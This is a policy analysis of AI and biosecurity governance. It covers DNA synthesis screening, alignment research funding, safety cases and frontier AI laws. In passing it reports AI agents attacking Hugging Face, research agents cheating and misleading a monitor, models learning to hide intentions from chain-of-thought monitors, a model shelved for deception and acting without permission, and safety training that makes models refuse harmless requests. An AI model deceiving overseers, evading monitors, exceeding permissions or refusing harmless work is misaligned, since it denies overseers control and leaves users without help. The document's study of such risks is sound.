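| European Union | A law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
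| New Zealand | A bill that has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if the bill passes |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though large suppliers such as BGI follow the IGSC protocol |

The EU proposal is the broadest of these, but it is not yet law. New Zealand's bill shows how a measure with little opposition can fail because of the legislation it is attached to.

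### Why DNA companies want the rule

Gammack, who heads a synthesis company that already screens, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a rival that skips it may win the customer. A rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage and so protect companies like his. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation might favour large firms, which can comply more easily than small ones.

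Gammack gives no figure for the cost of screening. Most of it probably comes from expert review, since at least two screening programs are now free. For example, a hypothetical company fills 10,000 orders a month at $100 each, and its software flags 1% of them. If an expert's time costs $100 per flagged order, reviews cost $10,000 a month, or 1% of revenue. If the price of an order falls to $20 and nothing else changes, reviews cost 5% of revenue. Prices for synthetic DNA have fallen a lot, and this has already tempted companies to screen less carefully. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a fixed list, but withdrew it after critics said it was less effective than the screening many firms already did.

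Biosecurity also appeals to AI companies. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists these groups as evidence of broad support. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* quotes the letter's warning that AI may "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them.

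The AI executives gave up little by signing, because the measure they endorsed would regulate DNA suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy likewise puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models. A separate White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous biological experiments but mostly does not restrict purely computational research. So far, fear of bioweapons has been more effective at justifying rules for laboratories than for AI developers. Anthropic has tried to connect biological risk to AI regulation. Its June 2026 proposals to governments would require frontier developers to test their models for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control.

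### What explains the delay?

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three from 2006 to 2018, and interpret the increase as one of Kingdon's policy windows. The count overstates the progress, because the 18 are reports, letters, strategies, executive orders and bills, and include no law passed by Congress.

Several bills would have changed that. The most prominent is a Senate bill that the Republican Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar joined (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, whoever funds the buyer. A Republican and a Democrat in the House have a narrower bill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early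 in its next term, which suggests that it did not expect them to pass in this one.

Fear of driving orders abroad explains little of the delay. A rule about what Americans may buy applies to foreign sellers too, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers have good reason to comply. A rule covering only American suppliers would leave a large gap, because China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Gammack worries about competitors that skip screening, wherever they are.

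The lack of a lead agency matters more. The health department wrote the early guidance, a White House office wrote the 2024 framework, NIST tests the software and the FBI receives the reports. Apart from controls on listed pathogens and toxins, the Congressional Research Service finds no single federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. Still, two presidents assigned the work by attaching conditions to research grants, so divided responsibility did not prevent a partial rule.

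Staff turnover and the change of president are the best explanation for the delay since 2025. The new administration discarded a working framework just as the framework was starting, then missed its own deadline by more than a year. Mehta and Hopkins say staff and budget cuts also stalled important biosecurity work at the health department. Neither turnover nor the change of president can explain why the government took until 2024 to impose any requirement, or why Congress has not passed a law.

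That longer delay had partly technical causes. In 2006, the advisory board found that scientists disagreed about which sequences were dangerous and how best to search for them, and in 2010 the health department declined to build a database of dangerous sequences because it thought this was not yet feasible. The guidance missing in October 2026 concerned much the same question. Legislators can support screening in principle without knowing what companies should look for, but regulators need to know this to punish violations.

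The stronger explanation for Congress's inaction is that screening has never been urgent enough to compete for its limited time. Mehta and Hopkins note that Congress has been passing fewer bills than ever. No attack with synthetic DNA has forced it to act, and voluntary screening may have made it easier to wait. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers were already following the guidance. According to ChinaTalk, biosecurity largely dropped off the administration's agenda after the 2025 order, and interest began to recover only after the government's dispute with Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face, neither of which involved a pathogen.

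This limits the broad-motive argument. Widespread fear of bioterrorism probably helped screening survive a change of president, since Trump revoked Biden's AI order but asked for a stricter version of its screening requirement. It also won over executives and legislators who disagree about much else. But none of them stood to lose much if the measure was delayed another year, whereas the chip bills advanced after a scandal and as part of the annual defence bill. Even the partial rule is not secure, because a future president can revise it and NIST has to do its share only if it has the funding.

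## Who funds alignment research, and is it used?

Alignment research can begin without a new law, so it avoids the delays in Congress that have held back DNA screening. It only needs funding from a government, company or foundation. But the results make AI safer only if developers use them, which can cost much more than the research did.

### Who pays, and how much?

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, one of the largest dedicated funds for independent alignment research. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia are also partners. The project received more than 800 applications from 42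 countries and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

The UK AI Security Institute said it would open a second funding round that summer. By August it considered a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, according to its *The Alignment Project*, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. Nobody had campaigned against the fund, but a grant programme can lapse without opposition because each round needs a new funding decision.

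American public funding is harder to add up because it is part of broader programmes. In 2023 the National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on understanding and controlling AI models, but gave no budget for it.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest private funder of alignment research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 financial year, but that covers all their causes, and global health has received the largest share of their giving. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants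 for technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The British government's opening sum was larger than Open Philanthropy's total for those projects that year.

Coefficient Giving has since made much larger grants. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the funder gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The grant is three times Transformer's total for 2024, though it may pay for several years of work.

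Stan also links a possible next wave of giving, worth $40 billion a year, to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Presumably only a fraction of that would go to alignment. Anthropic has now listed, but the money still depends on what AI companies are worth. Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which they have moved into a non-profit vehicle, was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Austin Chen asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) what would happen to safety budgets if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One person he consulted thought the drop might not matter much, since safety funding would also be less valuable then.

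Spending by AI companies is the hardest to establish. Much of the cost is computing time, and the same engineers may work on both safety and products. Training a chatbot to follow instructions could count as alignment research or as product development, so two companies doing identical work could report very different totals.

Staff counts also include people who don't work on alignment. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, a broader field than alignment. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but many of them study other risks, such as hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, imagines a world roughly like today's in which perhaps ten people inside each AI company try to put safety measures into practice. That group is much narrower than everyone with "safety" in their job title.

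Adding these figures together would be misleading because they cover different years and kinds of work, and some are promises while others are payments. They are still clearly small compared with spending on AI development, which Tuna puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $34 million) is roughly 0.03% of even $100 billion.

### Why hardly anyone objects

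A research grant doesn't require any company to delay a model or let inspectors in. In Wilson's terms, its costs are diffuse and taxpayers hardly notice them, while researchers who hope to receive the money have good reason to support it. AI companies can even benefit, for example if a university finds a way to stop models inventing facts.

British ministers argued for the Alignment Project mainly on economic grounds. At the launch, the UK government called trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and said that solving alignment would remove that barrier and keep Britain competitive. AI minister Kanishka Narayan made the same argument when OpenAI joined, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, talked at the launch about highly capable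 systems acting "in ways beyond our ability to control". He and the ministers could support the same grants without agreeing on which reason mattered more, as Sunstein would expect.

Trump's Action Plan argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. This is another reason to fund alignment research, and it has nothing to do with AI escaping control.

The Alignment Project is cheap and passed easily, which fits the view that low cost explains political success. But ministers also gave it a broad motive, so the breadth of that motive could be the explanation instead. A cheap grant programme with a narrow motive would have been a good test. The project does show that the broad motive need not be fear of attackers, since the hope of selling and using more AI worked just as well.

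### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra money, time or capability a developer gives up by choosing a safer AI system over a less safe one. For example, safety training can make a model less capable by causing it to refuse harmless requests. If the tax is low enough, most developers may adopt the safer method without a law requiring it. Sometimes the tax is negative because a method makes a model both safer and more useful.

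After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended automatic monitoring to more of its models' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that this adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Engineers who can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also reported significant costs and delays from moving its research to more secure systems.

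Suppose a company spends $200 million a year running its AI agents. Monitoring them would add 20%, or $40 million. The company is also considering delaying its next release by a month for extra safety tests, and some customers would switch to a rival during the delay. It thinks there is a 10% chance of an incident that would cost it $1 billion without these precautions, so if they work perfectly, they save it $100 million on average.

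| | Rival releases on time | Rival must run the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $40 million | $40 million |
| Sales lost during the extra month | $90 million | $20 million |
| Total alignment tax | $130 million | $60 million |
| Expected saving | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Skip the precautions | Pay for them |

The invented company cares about safety, but it would lose $30 million by acting alone. If a rule bound its rival, the company would choose to monitor, even though monitoring would cost the same. If an accident elsewhere convinced the company that its own risk was 15%, the expected saving would rise to $150 million, and it would pay for monitoring regardless of what its rival did. This may be part of why OpenAI expanded its monitoring only after the attack.

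OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that it had paused training of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI clearly has an interest in its competitors being held to the same standards, but its argument could still be right.

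### Which research should governments pay for?

Guest and colleagues' advice to favour safety over product improvements helps keep public money from replacing company money. The chance that someone else would have funded a project matters as much as the project's quality. If a company has a 90% chance of funding a project anyway, a grant adds only a tenth of the project's expected value. A project half as valuable that no company would fund is a much better use of the money.

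The Alignment Project funds some work that AI companies have little reason to do and some that they might well have paid for themselves. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue aims of its own. Companies that earn money from agents have little reason to develop a component like that. A group at Stanford is studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. It will also test whether a related change makes training faster and models better, which an AI company might well have paid for.

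Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI's own case for outside research, which is that independent teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The company particularly wants research that would still matter if today's methods stop working on more capable systems. It says its money gives it no influence over which projects the fund selects.

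Companies often have no commercial reason to use the alignment research that they have no commercial reason to fund. A grant for a method with a high alignment tax may produce an excellent paper without changing any product. Such research becomes useful if later work lowers that tax or a regulator requires the method. Funders who want quick results may be tempted instead to support methods that companies were about to adopt anyway.

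### Promises and known precautions

OpenAI made the best-known promise to fund alignment research. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

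OpenAI had announced no yearly schedule for the 20% and no way for outsiders to check it, so the company faced little penalty for falling short. The promise also covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more.

More recent evidence also shows developers falling short of what they know how to do. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well AI companies manage risk. In mid-2026 its highest score was Anthropic's 35%. A company that copied the best developer's practice on every item would score 59%. A low score doesn't prove that a company's models are misaligned, because SaferAI's scores don't measure how models behave.

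Five years ago Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought solving misalignment would require some fundamental insight. He now worries more about whether companies will be willing to take the 40 or so steps on his list. His view deserves weight because his organisation develops such steps, but this may also incline him to think well of them. If today's methods fail on far more capable systems, even a willing company would need new ones.

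Carelessness can also defeat a precaution that requires almost no resources. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes there, it may learn to hide those signs. Anthropic knows this but has still accidentally trained models on their chains of thought several times.

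### Can AI do the research more cheaply?

If AI systems could find good alignment methods themselves, safety work would need fewer human researchers, who are scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether they could, at Anthropic in August. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with users and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model to misbehave less.

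Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and submitted its code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could read one another's results.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

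(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score on an honesty test rises from 40% to 70%, for example, the method has closed 30 of a possible 60 points, or half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several tests for each kind of misbehaviour using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that imposed a high alignment tax by significantly harming the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

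Anthropic reports that the agents improved the models on all ten problems, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans attempted, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their failures and the humans could not revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but it also says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. An agent cost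 about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure, but that procedure also has to address problems outside the ten. Sonnet also had an advantage because it was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores.

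Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that future agents may try harder to avoid detection.

The main limitation is that the agents need a test that measures the problem, so they had nothing to optimise for failures that are new, very rare or visible only after days of work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, narrowed its claim in a later version by replacing "reliably" in the title with "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. If the results hold up, they would lower the alignment tax for problems that developers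 can already measure. They would also strengthen the case for spending public money on problems that nobody can measure yet, since companies will soon be able to fix the measurable ones for a few dollars an hour.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has recently proposed making some of this work a condition of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which accidents kill people have long used safety cases. An aircraft maker, for instance, has to show why its aircraft is safe enough rather than wait for someone else to show that it isn't.

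On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. A model can learn to cheat at this stage if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI wants a written argument before any such training run on a frontier model starts or continues. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in detail:

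1. The training team explains how it will prevent the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it in isolated systems and monitor what it does.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
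4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

Performance reviews for the people responsible for a run would also consider how they handled safety. This would give them a personal reason to accept the alignment tax, something the Superalignment promise never did.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that engineers can't predict the way they can in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would welcome the whole list but doubts it would be enough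 for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow model releases. OpenAI has also stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training. Outsiders have had little opportunity to judge how strictly it applies the new procedure. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors to examine alignment and safeguards during training. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

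Some insiders think procedures of this kind are not enough. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that the company's "culture is broken". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he complained that OpenAI releases systems and fixes problems afterwards, an approach he says guarantees periodic failures. He wants developers to hire people from industries that already manage dangerous technology. Senior leaders who hold vetoes may seldom use them in a company that rewards speed.

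### Does alignment research give companies cover?

Some critics of alignment research, including people who do it, worry that it helps companies build dangerous systems faster. A developer can use a promising but untested plan as an excuse to continue at full speed, and a politician who has just announced research grants can claim to have dealt with the problem. The research may also remove distrust as a commercial obstacle. British ministers funded it partly so that people would trust and use AI more. If the methods work only on today's models, that trust will be misplaced when more capable ones arrive.

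Defenders reply that companies would build the systems anyway, because competition drives them and a lack of alignment research has never stopped them. Without the research, a government that decided to slow development would have fewer safer methods to require and would not know how to use the time it gained. Greenblatt's estimates of how far political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover also depend partly on companies using the extra time to apply technical safety work. Cheaper safety methods would also reduce the need for agreements among rivals, which are much harder to get than research grants.

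The research can also give a company a reason to hold back a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without users' permission. Without ways to measure those faults, OpenAI might have released it. But Altman described the decision as fairly normal, since the model would not have been good for users. A company has good commercial reasons to hold back a product its customers would dislike, but weaker ones when customers would love the model and only its safety team distrusts it.

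## Which rules for AI developers have become law?

Laws can require companies to be cautious when they have no commercial reason to be. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws on the safety of frontier models, but the US Congress had passed none. The three state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and none requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

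### California's two bills

California offers the clearest comparison of success and failure, because state senator Scott Wiener wrote both of its main bills and both went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year later. Both bills applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only the largest developers reach.

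| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harm. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. | No duty of care. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish, report or follow their own safety plan. |
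| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. | None |
| Audits | An outside audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Disclosure | A public safety plan and audit report, with sensitive parts removed, and incident reports within 72 hours | A public safety plan from large developers, a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
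| Main opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and eight of California's members of Congress | Industry trade groups |

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $500 million on computing power for a model could have faced a $50 million penalty for a first violation. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law counts only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue as large.

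Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their use was. He also worried that it would give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53 selects models by size too, so his main objection can't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

The opposition had also changed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls the intervention by members of Congress against a state bill unusual. Anthropic had asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then cautiously judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and it liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than detailed technical requirements.

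Even SB 53 lost clauses before it reached Newsom. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also left fewer employees protected if they report a danger, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

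These changes are a good test of the broad-motive argument, which predicts that legislators will first give up clauses that guard only against loss of control. They dropped the shutdown duty, which is mainly useful against an escaped model, but they also dropped audits and liability, which would have protected people from hackers and terrorists too. SB 53 still lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. Legislators kept clauses that were cheap, whichever threat they addressed, so cost explains the bargaining better than the broad-motive argument does.

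### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in a single year. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after the legislature's leaders accepted a text much closer to SB 53. The new text dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

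Illinois followed with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on who may audit AI. Under AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state from 2029. They may not check their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of state-approved auditors. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out, but an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI later causes harm.

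Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The shutdown requirement that contributed to SB 1047's veto two years earlier is therefore under discussion again.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than any of the state laws. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect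 the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but the act still applies to the company. The Commission's power to fine these developers began only in August 2026, so its willingness to use that power is largely untested.

European governments have since delayed a different part of the act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The EU thus delayed duties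 that would have cost many ordinary businesses money, but quickly banned material that hardly anyone would defend.

### What has compliance shown?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, longer than any of the other American laws. Its most prominent test came that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident.

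The law's wording makes this less surprising. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted without a user's request in a way that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, so it would have been more likely to cover the attack. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

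*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait leave people exposed. The main argument for SB 53 is that it is meant to help with this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. But the law didn't require OpenAI to report the year's best-known loss of control. The public learned about it because the companies involved chose to publish what had happened.

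Ziosi also lists basic questions that California still had to settle in November, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters because a company can break the law by failing to follow its own plan. If vague plans are acceptable, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

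### Proposals in Washington

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, after publishing a much broader 269-page draft in June. The table compares it with two other proposals and with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies have already signed.

| Proposal | What it asks of developers | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
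|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Safety plans, reports on models, incident reports and outside audits | States could add no new duties in three of these areas | In a House committee |
| Trahan's revised version | The same, with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new ones | Stricter state laws would survive | Outline published, but no full text |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests for serious risks, safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular outside reviews | Overrides some laws on disclosure, outside reviews and incident reports | Shared privately with members of Congress |
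| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None, because it isn't a law | Signed on 29 September, voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order restricting or suspending work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No state law includes such a power. The order could cover the model's development and its use inside the company as well as its release. This matters for loss of control because a model can cause harm before any customer has used it.

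Anthropic's draft would make such an intervention much harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, with more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Outside reviewers who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the department. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an official who wants to punish them for other reasons, but a hearing takes time, and there may be little time if a model is copying itself to other computers.

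Support for the FRONTIER Act is broader than its progress suggests. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original co-sponsors, and by mid-November the bill had 11, from both parties. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that disclosure and outside audits already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

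Instead, Trahan may go ahead without her fellow sponsor Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January, when this Congress ends, will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

The White House Accord was quicker to arrange because it created no legal duties. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and promised to name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That anger is a real threat to firms that depend on export licences and government contracts, though the next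 president may not care whether they keep the accord.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption has caused more disagreement than any of the safety duties. The version technology companies want would stop states from regulating AI developers even where Congress had set no equivalent rule. Trade groups argue that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 different laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The small-business argument is weaker against the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year.

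CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumption that AI would spread faster without state laws.

Congress has repeatedly declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and that December negotiators kept a similar override out of the annual defence bill. Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

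Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed a compromise, a three-year pause on state laws about how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the pause, and one of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later called three years "a lifetime in AI."

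Trahan's answer is "floor preemption", under which the federal law sets a minimum. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. A federal ceiling would make seven days the rule everywhere, so New York would lose its 72-hour deadline. Under a floor, New York could keep its deadline, while California's usual 15-day deadline would shorten to seven. Laws that differ in more than one way are harder to compare. If a state demanded faster reports but counted fewer events as incidents, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective.

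The administration has influenced state laws without winning preemption. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, HB 286. The bill resembled SB 53 but added a plan for protecting children who use chatbots. It had passed a House committee with no votes against it. It then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back in 2027.

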